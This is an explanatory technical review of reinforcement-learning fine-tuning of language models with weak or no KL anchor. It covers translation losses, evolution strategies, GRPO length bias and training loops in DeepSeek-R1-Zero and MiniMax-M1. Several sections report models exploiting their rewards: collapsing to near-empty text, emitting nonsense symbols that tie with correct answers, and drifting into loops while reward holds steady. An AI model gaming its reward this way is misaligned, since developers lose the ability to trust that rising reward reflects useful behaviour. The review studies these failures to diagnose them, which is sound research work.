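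## When can training succeed without an explicit anchor?

Some models improve when trained with neither a KL penalty nor a likelihood loss. GPT-2's outputs shrank to a few tokens under the LM loss, but policy gradient on edit distance produced better greedy-decoded text than the baseline. Captioning models trained on CIDEr kept about half of their gain after researchers removed the spurious endings. Machine translation has used this kind of training the longest, with mostly good results.

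### Gains in translation

Shen and colleagues took the likelihood-trained model with the best validation score, then fine-tuned it with minimum risk training, using negative sentence-level BLEU as the loss. BLEU rose on every test set.

| Direction | Likelihood | MRT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–French | 29.88 | 31.30 | 1.42 |
| English–German | 16.45 | 18.02 | 1.57 |
| Chinese–English, average of five test sets | 31.75 | 38.14 | 6.39 |

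They suggest that Chinese–English gained more because its test sets have four reference translations per sentence instead of one, and because the two languages are less alike. Two people also compared translations of 100 Chinese sentences without knowing which model had produced them. They preferred MRT's translation about 54% of the time and the likelihood model's about 23%, so the gain was not limited to BLEU. Training was also stable. The validation score rose steeply for about 30 hours, then kept improving slowly with slight oscillations.

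Later gains were smaller. Welleck and Cho list two German–English results from earlier work, in which MRT added 0.24 and 0.50 BLEU. The 0.24 gain comes from *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (Edunov, Ott and colleagues, 2018), which also reports 41.5 BLEU on a large English–French task, on par with the best systems of the time. Edunov and colleagues tested several sequence-level losses and also combined such losses with token-level likelihood. The sequence-level losses performed similarly, which would be unlikely if any had caused a collapse.

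The choice of loss still mattered. Shen and colleagues trained Chinese–English models on BLEU, TER and NIST, and scored each model on all three metrics. TER is an error rate, so lower is better. NIST is a variant of BLEU that gives more weight to rarer word sequences.

| Training loss | BLEU | TER | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 30.48 | 60.85 | 8.26 |
| BLEU | 36.71 | 53.48 | 8.90 |
| TER | 30.14 | 53.83 | 6.02 |
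| NIST | 32.32 | 56.85 | 8.90 |

Training on TER improved TER by seven points but lowered NIST by more than a quarter. Shorter translations would explain this, because TER favours them while BLEU and NIST penalise them. If so, the model had begun to produce shorter outputs, though they were still far from empty.

Shen and colleagues' training also had a partial anchor, since the candidates always included the human translation, which has the best possible BLEU score and so gains probability. Their small $\alpha$ preserved this effect. An $\alpha$ of 0.005 gave the best results, while 0.1 lowered BLEU sharply. If the human translation is $e^{40}$ times less probable than the most probable candidate, it has almost no weight in the update when $\alpha = 1$. When $\alpha = 0.005$, it has $e^{-0.2}$, or 82%, of that candidate's weight.

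### Why a reference-based loss leaves little room to drift

Welleck and Cho point out that translation losses concentrate on matching a reference and so resemble a 0–1 loss, which is 0 for an exact match with the reference $Y^*$ and 1 for anything else. The expected value of a 0–1 loss and its gradient are

$$C(\theta) = 1 - p_\theta(Y^* \mid X), \qquad \nabla_\theta C(\theta) = -\,p_\theta(Y^* \mid X)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(Y^* \mid X)$$

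When a loss accepts only the human reference text, the gradient of the expected loss is the gradient of the likelihood loss multiplied by the model's probability of that text. Training on it therefore pushes the model in the same direction as likelihood training, without a separate anchor.

The more predictable the text is, the more strongly the loss pulls the model toward the reference. A twenty-word translation with a negative log-likelihood of 8 nats has a probability of about 0.0003, which is small but not negligible over many sentences. An average Wikipedia continuation has a probability of around $10^{-143}$, so the pull is effectively zero. BLEU and edit distance give partial credit, so their signal is stronger than these probabilities suggest, but the difference in predictability helps explain why a reference-based loss constrains a translator more than a model that continues articles.

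Translation models also start close to the goal. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) estimate that their likelihood-trained model already ranked the reference's next token first in about two thirds of contexts. Training tends to be short, too. When researchers trained translation models on one metric at a time, BLEU and BERTScore stopped improving within 300 steps.

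Stopping rules also protect against degenerate outputs. Translation researchers usually keep the model with the best BLEU on held-out sentences, and BLEU falls sharply when outputs become empty or repetitive. Under the LM loss, however, keeping the model with the best task loss selects the one with the shortest outputs.

### Does the reward do any of the work?

A translation model could also stay stable because the reward barely affects it. Choshen and colleagues argued that this often happens, and that reinforcement learning mainly raises the probability of the tokens that were already most likely, which they call the peakiness effect.

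Sampling alone can make a likely token more probable, even when every output gets the same reward. Suppose a model gives token A a probability of 0.9 and token B 0.1, and every output gets a reward of 1. On average, nine updates in ten sample A and make it more probable. The tenth samples B and moves the scores nine times as far in the other direction, so the average change in the scores is zero. But a short run may contain too few of these larger updates to cancel the others, which leaves A more probable than it was at the start.

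Choshen and colleagues first simulated the choice of a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, starting from distributions taken from a real translation model. The reward was 2 for the target token, 1 for the ten tokens that were most probable at the start, and 0 for all others. Within 100,000 updates, policy gradient made the target the most probable token only if it had started as the second most probable. When the target started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates. Meanwhile, the model became almost deterministic, with entropy falling from about 3 to 0.001.

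They then trained a German–English model with policy gradient, sampling one token at a time and estimating each token's reward from the BLEU of sampled completions. Test set BLEU rose from 30.31 to 30.73, and to 30.72 when they replaced the reward with a constant 1. With the BLEU-based reward, average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82, and the main change in ranking was that some reference tokens moved from second place to first. In about half of the contexts where the starting model had ranked another token first, the reference token was fourth or lower, and the simulation predicts little progress in those cases.

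Choshen and colleagues also proved that MRT does not optimise the expected reward. In their example, three outputs have rewards of 1, 0 and 0.5 and probabilities of $\theta$, $2\theta^2$ and $1-\theta-2\theta^2$. The expected reward is highest at $\theta = 0.25$, where it is 0.5625, but MRT with two samples settles at about $\theta = 0.295$, where it is 0.5605. This difference is tiny, and the example does not show that MRT misses the optimum by much in practice.

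Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied with experiments in two settings. They trained one German–English model by likelihood on IWSLT14, a collection of translated talks, and another on the WMT15 data. They then trained both on IWSLT14 sentences with BLEU as the reward, so the first model had already seen the sentences and their translations, while the second had to adapt to a new domain. They repeated each run three times, without a likelihood term or KL penalty. They also left the human translation out of MRT's five candidates because Edunov and colleagues had found that including it destabilised training.

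The last column of the table shows how much the average probability of the reference's tokens changed when the second model adapted to the talks.

| Training | BLEU, same domain | BLEU, new domain | Probability of reference tokens, new domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.12 | 20.35 | – |
| Policy gradient, constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 | −0.123 |
| Policy gradient, BLEU | 34.24 | 22.62 | +0.095 |
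| Policy gradient, BLEU minus a running average | 34.40 | 24.53 | +0.103 |
| MRT, BLEU | 34.68 | 27.08 | +0.126 |
| Likelihood training on the references | – | 29.38 | – |

In the familiar domain, no method gained much more than half a BLEU point, which may be why Choshen and colleagues could not distinguish a real reward from a constant one. In the new domain, the real reward raised the score by up to 6.7 BLEU, while the constant reward did not raise it at all. The constant-reward score is identical to the starting model's in all three runs, evidently because further training only lowered the score and the researchers kept the starting model. A lower learning rate prevented the decline but added only 0.09 BLEU.

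Both kinds of reward made the distributions more peaked, and the constant reward had the larger effect, so greater confidence alone can't explain the gains. In both the reply and the study by Choshen and colleagues, however, reinforcement learning added little when the model had already learned the data by likelihood.

The last column is the most direct evidence that a loss can replace an explicit anchor. Training on BLEU made human translations more probable, although the objective did not measure their probability, whereas training with a constant reward made them less probable. This evidence is weaker than a stable perplexity would be, because an average can hide a few tokens whose probability has fallen to almost zero, which perplexity would reveal. Still, MRT came within 2.3 BLEU of likelihood training on the references, which would be very unlikely if training had erased much of what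 the model had learned about human text.

### Searching over parameters instead of words

Policy gradient and MRT both explore by sampling different words. Welleck and Cho's own method, MLE-guided parameter search (MGS), explores by changing the model's parameters. Each update has five steps:

1. Generate an output for every prompt in a batch and compute the average task loss, $C(\theta)$.
2. Compute the likelihood update $g$ for the same batch, which is the step that would make its human texts more probable.
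3. Draw four candidate changes $\Delta_k$ to the parameters. Each has an even chance of being random noise around zero or random noise around $g$.
4. Apply each change to the original parameters, generate the outputs again and compute the new average loss.
5. Update the parameters by a weighted average of the four changes, with much more weight on those that lowered the loss.

If $q(\Delta)$ is the probability density from which step 3 draws the changes, the unnormalised weight of a change is

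$$w_k = \frac{\exp\big(\alpha\,[\,C(\theta) - C(\theta+\Delta_k)\,]\big)}{q(\Delta_k)}$$

The division corrects for the fact that the method proposes some changes more often than others. The value of $\alpha$ controls how strongly the weights favour improvements. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and one change lowers the loss from 140 to 138 while another raises it to 141, their weights before the division are $e^{2}$ and $e^{-1}$, so the first gets 95% of the total.

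This design has two advantages. First, it can use greedy decoding during training, so greedy outputs that fail to stop affect the loss directly, whereas ancestral sampling almost never produces non-terminating outputs. Second, each weight depends on the loss of a whole batch, which is less noisy than the loss of a single output.

The table gives the results for GPT-2 on the Wikipedia test set with greedy decoding, averaged over five seeds. The policy gradient and MRT runs include likelihood updates, in the proportion Welleck and Cho selected for each.

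| Training | Task loss | LM loss | Edit distance | Non-termination | Repetition | Average length | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | – | 157.6 | 0.945 | 0.344 | 0.530 | 228.1 | 21.3 |
| MGS | LM loss | 64.9 | 0.937 | 0.012 | 0.046 | 22.8 | 22.0 |
| MRT | LM loss | 57.4 | 0.948 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 16.9 | 25.8 |
| Policy gradient | LM loss | 48.4 | 0.967 | 0.000 | 0.002 | 3.8 | 30.7 |
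| MGS | Edit distance | 78.2 | 0.925 | 0.037 | 0.098 | 44.0 | 21.6 |
| MRT | Edit distance | 138.7 | 0.929 | 0.227 | 0.472 | 178.4 | 23.2 |
| Policy gradient | Edit distance | 103.0 | 0.904 | 0.051 | 0.246 | 68.5 | 24.5 |
| Human text | – | – | – | 0.000 | 0.011 | 107.9 | – |

MGS almost eliminated endless outputs and most repetition while raising perplexity by less than one point. Perplexity also varied little across seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.1 under the LM loss, compared with 7.3 for policy gradient.

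But the outputs were short, averaging 22.8 tokens under the LM loss, about a fifth of the human length. Welleck and Cho expected this, because likelihood-trained models are biased towards short sequences. Judging by their samples, the model usually wrote one or two complete sentences and stopped. For the prefix about a song on the Joshua Tree Tour, it finished the title and added "was performed by the band." Such an output is much more useful than an empty string, but the model was moving towards the same optimum as under policy gradient, though it had not gone as far.

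### Is the likelihood gradient an anchor under another name?

Welleck and Cho credit the stable perplexity to the likelihood gradient. To test its role, they ran the search under the LM loss with each half of the candidate distribution alone. These are validation results:

| Candidate changes | LM loss | Non-termination | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 146.4 | 0.379 | 20.9 |
| Noise around zero | 143.0 | 0.348 | 20.9 |
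| Noise around the likelihood update | 141.6 | 0.351 | 20.9 |
| Both | 59.2 | 0.013 | 22.1 |

Neither half achieved much alone, so the likelihood gradient helped the search find improvements. The ablation doesn't show whether it also kept perplexity low, because perplexity stayed low in the runs with only one half as well, since those runs barely changed the model.

The method divides by $q$ to make the update independent of how it proposes changes. As the number of candidates grows, the update approaches one that depends only on the task loss, so in theory the likelihood gradient does not act as an anchor.

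With four candidates, the likelihood update does influence training, but only when it is useful for the task. Candidates around it had most of the weight early in the GPT-2 run and contributed only occasionally afterwards. Mixed-in likelihood updates, by contrast, happen at a fixed rate whether or not they raise the task loss. When human text and the task loss conflict, MGS can give the likelihood candidates little or no weight, and its short outputs suggest that it did.

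Lowering $\alpha$ makes the four weights more equal, so the likelihood candidates count for more even when they do not lower the loss. The search then behaves more like ordinary training with a likelihood anchor. Welleck and Cho found that performance got worse when the weights were too equal or too concentrated.

In translation, the candidates' weights were nearly equal, with a standard deviation of only 0.005 to 0.025, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for GPT-2. The likelihood candidates still had about 46% of the weight at the end of training, so much of each update was a likelihood step. The method raised German–English BLEU from 34.71 to 35.03, a gain similar to those from MRT. Welleck and Cho suspect that translation losses are so close to what likelihood training already optimises that it is hard to find changes that improve on it.

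A simpler explanation for the stable perplexity is that MGS didn't optimise the loss as far. It ended at an LM loss of 64.9, while policy gradient reached 48.4. But this can't fully explain the difference, because MRT's perplexity rose by 4.5 points and MGS's by only 0.7, even though MRT's outputs were only about six tokens shorter. A researcher could distinguish between the explanations by removing the likelihood candidates after the early phase and checking whether perplexity then rises.

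### Evolution strategies and short answers

Searching over parameters with no likelihood gradient had failed for Welleck and Cho. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, made it work on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Their method, evolution strategies, creates 30 copies of the model and adds different random noise $\varepsilon_n$ to all the parameters of each copy. Each copy answers the prompts by greedy decoding and receives a reward. The update is

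$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} Z_n\,\varepsilon_n$$

where $N$ is the number of copies, $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and $Z_n$ is a copy's reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation. Noise that led to above-average rewards is added and noise that led to below-average ones is subtracted. The update contains no KL penalty and no likelihood term.

One of their experiments used a reward that invites degenerate answers. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to be concise by rewarding it only for matching the length of a short correct answer:

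$$R = -\,\big|\,\text{length of the response} - \text{length of the short answer}\,\big|$$

For "Solve: 3 + 5 =", the short answer is "8", so any single character gets the best possible reward. An empty response scores slightly worse. The only other training prompt was a question about whether penguins can fly, with the answer "No". Qiu and colleagues tested the model on eight further prompts, such as one about the capital of France, and sampled 20 responses to each.

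They compared evolution strategies with GRPO at several KL weights, using four runs of 1,000 iterations for each setting. The table shows the settings with a mean reward above 0.85. The formula gives at most zero, so these rewards must have been rescaled, apparently with 1 as the best value.

| Method | KL weight | Reward | KL divergence from the starting model | Nonsense answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
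| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | In some runs, left out of these averages |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | In some runs, left out of these averages |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | None |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | None |
| Evolution strategies, less noise | No penalty | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | None |
| Evolution strategies, more noise | No penalty | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | None |

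With a KL weight of 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Evolution strategies never did, and their results varied much less between runs. The averages in the first two rows leave out the runs with nonsense, so they overstate GRPO's performance. This omission may also explain why GRPO's KL divergence is, unexpectedly, lowest with no penalty.

The reward gives the correct answer, "8", the same score as a stray symbol, so without a penalty both are equally good under the objective. With a KL penalty of any size, the optimum keeps the ratio of the starting probabilities of two outputs with equal rewards, and the starting model surely gives "8" a higher probability. So if a model trained using GRPO with a KL weight of 0.01 wrote nonsense on a training prompt, training had not reached the optimum of its objective. On the test prompts, the model could also have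 written nonsense because it generalised badly from two examples.

Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. First, GRPO adds randomness at every token, so it has many chances to sample a symbol that earns a high reward and then reinforce it, whereas evolution strategies add noise once, to the parameters, and decode greedily. Second, evolution strategies optimise the average reward of many slightly different models, so an exploit that works only for one precise set of parameters scores poorly. Qiu and colleagues describe part of this account as a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence.

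The second explanation applies only to fragile exploits. A model that ends every output immediately with high confidence would probably keep doing so if a little noise were added to its weights, so averaging over nearby models would not penalise it. Training GPT-2 with MGS on the LM loss, where shorter text scores better, still shortened the outputs. The conciseness experiment is therefore evidence about rewards with many tied optima, and it does not show that training would succeed when the best output is degenerate.

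The comparison also depends on how well the researchers tuned GRPO. In their tests, it reached rewards above 0.85 only at the highest of four learning rates, the same rate that produced the nonsense. They also trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown, a task of combining numbers to reach a target, and reported an accuracy of 37.3% for evolution strategies and at most 14.8% for GRPO. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, trained the same model on the same task and got 53.0% for evolution strategies and 56.4% for GRPO. GRPO was ahead in seven of their eight comparisons, by about four points or less in six of them and by 22 points on Countdown with Llama-3.2-1B. They suggest that differences in implementation, settings or evaluation may explain the discrepancy.

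### What evolution strategies forget

Abdi and colleagues also measured what the model lost while training on Countdown by tracking its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible continuations. With evolution strategies, Countdown accuracy was close to its peak after about 200 iterations, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best value. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 iterations, evolution strategies had changed the parameters about 1,000 times as much as GRPO had. They acknowledge that they tracked only one earlier skill, and that using more than 30 copies would make the updates less noisy.

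Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, removed the KL penalty from GRPO, so neither of the two methods they compared had an explicit anchor. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on four tasks in sequence, with 200 examples per task. The methods reached similar accuracy but had different side effects.

| | Starting model | Evolution strategies | GRPO, no KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
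| MMLU (general knowledge) | 77.5% | 73.8% | 78.3% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 79.7% | 81.9% | 78.4% |
| Size of parameter change | – | 173.0 | 1.84 |

After training on Countdown alone, evolution strategies had a lower KL divergence on that task than GRPO (0.21 nats compared with 0.38), in line with Qiu and colleagues' finding. But the changes spread to other tasks: training on mathematics moved the model's answers to chemistry questions by 0.62 nats with evolution strategies and by 0.01 with GRPO. Relative to the change on the trained task, the drift on other tasks was on average 2.3 times as large with evolution strategies, though it varied widely across the three seeds. Hoy and colleagues conclude that the KL advantage Qiu and colleagues reported is not universal.

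They explain the drift as a random walk. Most directions in parameter space have little effect on the reward, so the update in those directions is an average of random noise. The expected size of the total change after $T$ iterations with $d$ parameters is then

$$\|\Delta\theta\| \approx \alpha\sqrt{\frac{d\,T}{N}}$$

With their settings of $\alpha = 0.00075$ and $N = 30$, and about 4 billion parameters, this gives 87 after 100 iterations and 173 after 400, close to the measured values of 87.3 and 173.0. Almost all of the movement was therefore noise, and a meaningless reward would have produced about as much. Small random changes can leave behaviour intact for a while, but they accumulate. When Hoy and colleagues ran 300 iterations per task instead of 100, accuracy on the earlier tasks dropped sharply.

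This kind of damage comes from the training method and can occur even when the reward has no degenerate optimum. Lower learning rates, fewer iterations or more copies would reduce it. Both follow-up studies rewarded correct answers, so neither retested whether evolution strategies avoid nonsense when the reward depends only on length.

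## Does the collapse still occur in today's reinforcement learning?

Current language models are far stronger than GPT-2, and reinforcement learning for reasoning usually rewards a correct final answer. An empty output contains no answer and so gets no reward, which removes the optimum that led GPT-2 to produce empty outputs under the LM loss. Loops, runaway length and nearly empty outputs still occur during training, but their causes are more varied, and much of the evidence comes from developers' accounts of single runs.

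### What a checked answer rules out

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, uses a typical reward of 1 for a correct answer to a mathematics problem and −1 for anything else. Under this rule, no empty, looping or endless output can score higher than a correct answer. But every wrong output gets the same −1, whether it is empty, stuck in a loop or one mistake away from the solution. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* that a correct answer also earns the same reward whether it takes 50 tokens or 2,000.

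Other parts of the training therefore determine output length, which can drift either way. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compared three ways of training a model to answer questions about sound. With plain GRPO, outputs shrank to almost nothing, because the model could earn the reward with a terse answer and no reasoning. Adding a reward for the reasoning steps and a length penalty kept the length stable. With the reasoning reward but no length penalty, outputs grew without limit.

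### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is an important case because DeepSeek trained it without supervised examples of reasoning. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company applied GRPO to a likelihood-trained base model, with 16 outputs per question. The reward had two equally weighted parts, one for a correct answer and one for putting the reasoning between the right tags. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models at this stage because large-scale training tends to exploit them.

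Accuracy on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 steps, and outputs became much longer. Accuracy and output length both jumped at step 8,200, when the developers doubled the length limit from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens.

The run's KL penalty was weak. With a coefficient of 0.001, one extra point of reward outweighs a divergence of up to 1,000 nats. Always producing an output that initially had a one-in-a-million probability requires a divergence of only 13.8 nats. The developers also replaced the reference model with the current one every 400 steps, about 26 times, so the penalty could slow the model's drift but did not tie it to the original model.

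DeepSeek's model card lists "endless repetition" among R1-Zero's problems, along with poor readability and language mixing. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek first trained on thousands of examples of readable, conversational reasoning, which it calls cold-start data. It then used reinforcement learning with an added reward for keeping to one language, followed by more supervised training and a final round of reinforcement learning.

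This observation comes from one training run. The reward did not favour loops, and the developers changed several things between the two models, so we can't tell how much the cold-start data reduced repetition. The changes didn't eliminate repetition either. DeepSeek's usage advice for the R1 series is to set the temperature between 0.5 and 0.7 to prevent endless repetition or incoherent output.

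### Why long wrong answers can be cheap

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, traced part of the growth in length to a detail of GRPO, which averages the loss over the tokens in each output. Leaving aside the clipping of large updates, each token of output $i$ gets a push of

$$\frac{A_i}{G\,|o_i|}, \qquad A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

where $A_i$ is called the output's advantage, $G$ is the number of outputs in the group and $|o_i|$ is the length of the output. A positive push makes the token more probable.

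Suppose a group has four outputs, two right with a reward of 1 and two wrong with a reward of 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantage is 1 for each right output and −1 for each wrong one. The table gives the push on each token in thousandths. In the last column, training divides by the group's total of 4,400 tokens instead of by each output's length.

| Output | Advantage | Divided by its own length | Divided by the group's tokens |
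|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 200 tokens | +1 | +1.25 | +0.23 |
| Right, 2,000 tokens | +1 | +0.125 | +0.23 |
| Wrong, 200 tokens | −1 | −1.25 | −0.23 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −1 | −0.125 | −0.23 |

Suppose the model has made a mistake and can either give its wrong answer now, at 200 tokens, or continue for another 1,800 tokens and then give it. Both choices earn zero reward, but if training divides each output's loss by its length, each token of the short output is penalised ten times as heavily. Training therefore shifts probability from stopping to continuing. A loop that fills a 20,000-token limit receives only a hundredth of the short answer's penalty per token.

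For correct answers, the same division favours short ones. The bias disappears when every answer in a group is wrong, because all the advantages are then zero.

Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO, that divides each output's loss by the same constant and no longer divides by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematics problems with both versions. Outputs grew longer in both runs as the reward rose. With GRPO they kept growing after the reward had levelled off, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the test sets substantially shorter. This controlled comparison supports their account, but it doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length because the two versions differ in two respects. They also found division by length in all five open implementations of PPO that they examined, although it isn't in the PPO formula.

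*RL in Name Only?* (2025) gives the same explanation and reports that a fine-tuning method that learned from right and wrong answers produced longer outputs than one that learned only from right answers. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) accepts the arithmetic but argues that the two biases roughly cancel in GRPO, because right and wrong answers contribute about equally to an update. It argues that the problem is worse in GSPO, a later method that clips updates for whole outputs at a time.

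*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of failures in this kind of training, describes runs in which typical length climbs over 100 to 200 steps while accuracy stays flat. It recommends either Dr. GRPO or averaging the loss within each output, the practice Liu and colleagues blame. The direction of the bias may explain this contradiction, because the long answers in those runs were often correct, and for correct answers averaging within each output favours shorter text.

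### Outputs cut off at the limit

An output that reaches the length limit usually has no final answer, so a correctness reward treats it as wrong. The DAPO paper argues that this adds noise, because it punishes sound reasoning for being too long. In its experiments, leaving truncated outputs out of the loss made training more stable and raised accuracy on AIME from 30% to 36%.

When training leaves these outputs out, no update directly lowers the probability of a loop that runs to the limit. Updates can still lower it indirectly, depending on how the training computes the group's average reward. Suppose 6 of 16 outputs are right, 6 are wrong and 4 are truncated, with rewards of 1, −1 and −1. If the average includes the truncated outputs, it is −0.25. Before any division, each right answer then has an advantage of 1.25 and each wrong one −0.75, for a total of +3 over the finished outputs.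 On balance, finished outputs become more probable and truncated ones less probable. If the average covers only finished outputs, it is zero, the advantages cancel, and nothing encourages the model to stop.

DAPO's developers later added a penalty that does encourage stopping. With a limit of $L_{\max}$ tokens and a final stretch of $L_{\text{cache}}$ tokens, it is

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\[2pt] \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & \text{if } L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\[2pt] -1 & \text{if } |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

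Their limit was 20,480 tokens, and the penalty applied over the last 4,096. An output of up to 16,384 tokens has no penalty, and one of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. A correct answer that just fits within the limit still earns 0, while a short wrong one earns −1, so the penalty never makes it worthwhile to give up a correct answer for a shorter wrong one.

It raised accuracy from 38% to 41%. Switching to the loss in the last column of the table above, which treats all tokens in a group equally, added another point and made the growth in length healthier. The developers had noticed that very long outputs often contained gibberish and repeated words, which the original loss barely penalised. They made these changes one after another, so each gain depends on the earlier changes, and a gain of one point could be noise.

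The effect of both remedies depends on how many truncated outputs are loops. Excluding truncated outputs protects useful reasoning if most are unfinished arguments, but if most are loops, it leaves out the outputs that training most needs to correct. Direct measurements are scarce. *MamaReason* (2026) examined outputs from clinical models whose reasoning did not finish within 3,000 tokens. After reinforcement learning, 92 of the unfinished outputs had run to the limit, and the two shorter ones both ended in an exact cycle. Three shorter outputs from the version trained only on supervised examples also ended in exact cycles, so reinforcement learning was not necessary for the loops.

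Length alone can't show whether the other 92 were looping. *ShortOPD* (2026) describes a detector that checks for loops during training by searching the last 512 tokens for cycles of one to ten tokens. It counts an output as a clean truncation only if the output reaches the length limit without such a cycle. The detector would miss a repeated sentence of 30 tokens, so its count of clean truncations would include some loops.

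### Cutting off loops in MiniMax-M1

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), from the Chinese company MiniMax, gives the most detailed first-hand account of loops in a large training run. The model has 456 billion parameters and was trained on mathematics, programming and general tasks with no KL penalty. Complex prompts sometimes led to very long, repetitive outputs whose large gradients could destabilise training. Searching for repeated strings did not work well because the patterns varied too much. Token probabilities rise sharply once a loop begins, so the developers instead stopped any output in which 3,000 consecutive tokens each had a probability above 0.99.

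The rule is stricter than its 0.99 threshold suggests. If each token had a probability of 0.99, the chance of sampling 3,000 of them in a row would be about 8 × 10⁻¹⁴. For that chance to reach 50%, the average probability would have to be about 0.9998. An output that triggers the rule is therefore almost certainly in a state it would not soon leave. MiniMax reports that the rule prevented the instability and sped up generation. The rule was meant to end loops early and did not penalise the repeated text.

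Another problem appeared as the developers raised the length limit from 40,000 to 80,000 tokens in stages. Late in each stage, the ends of long outputs became garbled and perplexity on the generated text rose. The developers found that wrong outputs were lengthening faster than correct ones and reaching the limit sooner. The last part of the window therefore contained mostly text from wrong outputs, and the negative updates accumulated there.

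They blame this partly on a loss that weights all tokens equally, which DAPO's developers had adopted to penalise bad long outputs more. Under that loss, a long wrong output gets a larger total update, which lowers the probability of its tokens. Lowering one token's probability raises that of others whether or not they make sense, so enough of these updates could plausibly produce gibberish. Dividing each output's loss by its length instead penalises long wrong answers too little, while weighting all tokens equally can concentrate many negative updates at the end of the window.

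MiniMax combined the two kinds of averaging, stopped repetitive outputs early and limited the size of updates more tightly. Because it made these changes together in one run, its account is good evidence that the failure occurred but weaker evidence about the cause. MiniMax also reduced the share of synthetic reasoning problems after seeing outputs on them become repetitive and destabilise training with long contexts.

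### Training with little or no KL penalty

DAPO drops the KL penalty on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway. Liu and colleagues see no need for the penalty when a program checks the answers, because such a program is equally accurate on any text. A learned reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and the penalty keeps the language model's outputs close to such text.

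This argument covers errors in the reward but not ties. A checker gives a loop and a sensible failed attempt the same score, and the KL penalty would break the tie in favour of whichever was more probable at the start of training. The argument also does not apply when another language model grades the answers.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) used such graders, with no effective KL penalty. In its runs on legal and financial questions, average output length grew from about 1,900 and 2,400 tokens to about 4,900, just under the limit of 5,000. By the end, between 35% and 96% of outputs were truncated, and in one run on financial questions the share rose from 9% to 96%. The drift occurred with every grader tested, which suggests that no single grader caused it. But all these runs used the same settings, so a run with a stronger KL penalty would be needed to tell whether the lack of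 one was the cause.

In another of its runs, the average output instead fell from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49, and the model ended up scoring below its untrained baseline. GPT-2 reached the same length under the LM loss. A current model trained with a grader meant to judge quality can therefore still collapse to almost empty text. It is unclear whether this grader rewarded the short outputs or the training itself went wrong.

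*What Broke & Why* describes a similar pattern for loops. When the reward includes surface features such as length, keywords or format and the KL penalty is weak, the outputs turn into loops or nonsense within 50 to 150 steps, while the reward holds steady or rises. The paper recommends a repetition penalty and a KL coefficient of at least 0.005, five times DeepSeek's. This advice is based on experience rather than a controlled study.

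A much larger coefficient is no guarantee. *ProofVerifier* (2026) used 0.05 to train models that check mathematical proofs, and training still collapsed occasionally, with a sudden drop in accuracy and a sharp change in length. Just before a collapse, the reasoning often became visibly odd while the final verdict was still correct. A reward that depends only on the verdict would miss this warning. (Coefficients from different projects are only roughly comparable, since their effect depends on the scale of the reward.)

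Models that search for information while they reason can fail in the same way. *Language-Coupled Reinforcement Learning for Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that a competing search model's reward collapsed at around step 160 and its outputs grew uncontrollably.

### Penalties that shorten reasoning too much

Long reasoning takes a lot of compute, so many developers add a small reward for brevity to the reward for correct answers. This brings back a preference for short text, which rewarding correctness alone does not create. In the conciseness experiment with evolution strategies and GRPO, by contrast, length was the whole reward.

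Lee and colleagues tested such additions on Qwen3-1.7B, using GRPO with 16 outputs per problem. Every correct answer earned a bonus of up to 0.3 for being short. They also applied a length term with weight $\beta$ to wrong answers, training once with each of three weights and twice with $\beta = 0$, from different random seeds. The table gives accuracy on MATH-500 and average length in tokens.

| Step | $\beta = 0$, one seed | $\beta = 0$, another seed | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta = 0.10$ |
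|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 5,553 | 88.8% / 5,553 |
| 400 | 88.6% / 4,678 | 87.8% / 2,778 | 87.8% / 2,879 | 88.0% / 3,366 | 86.8% / 3,874 |
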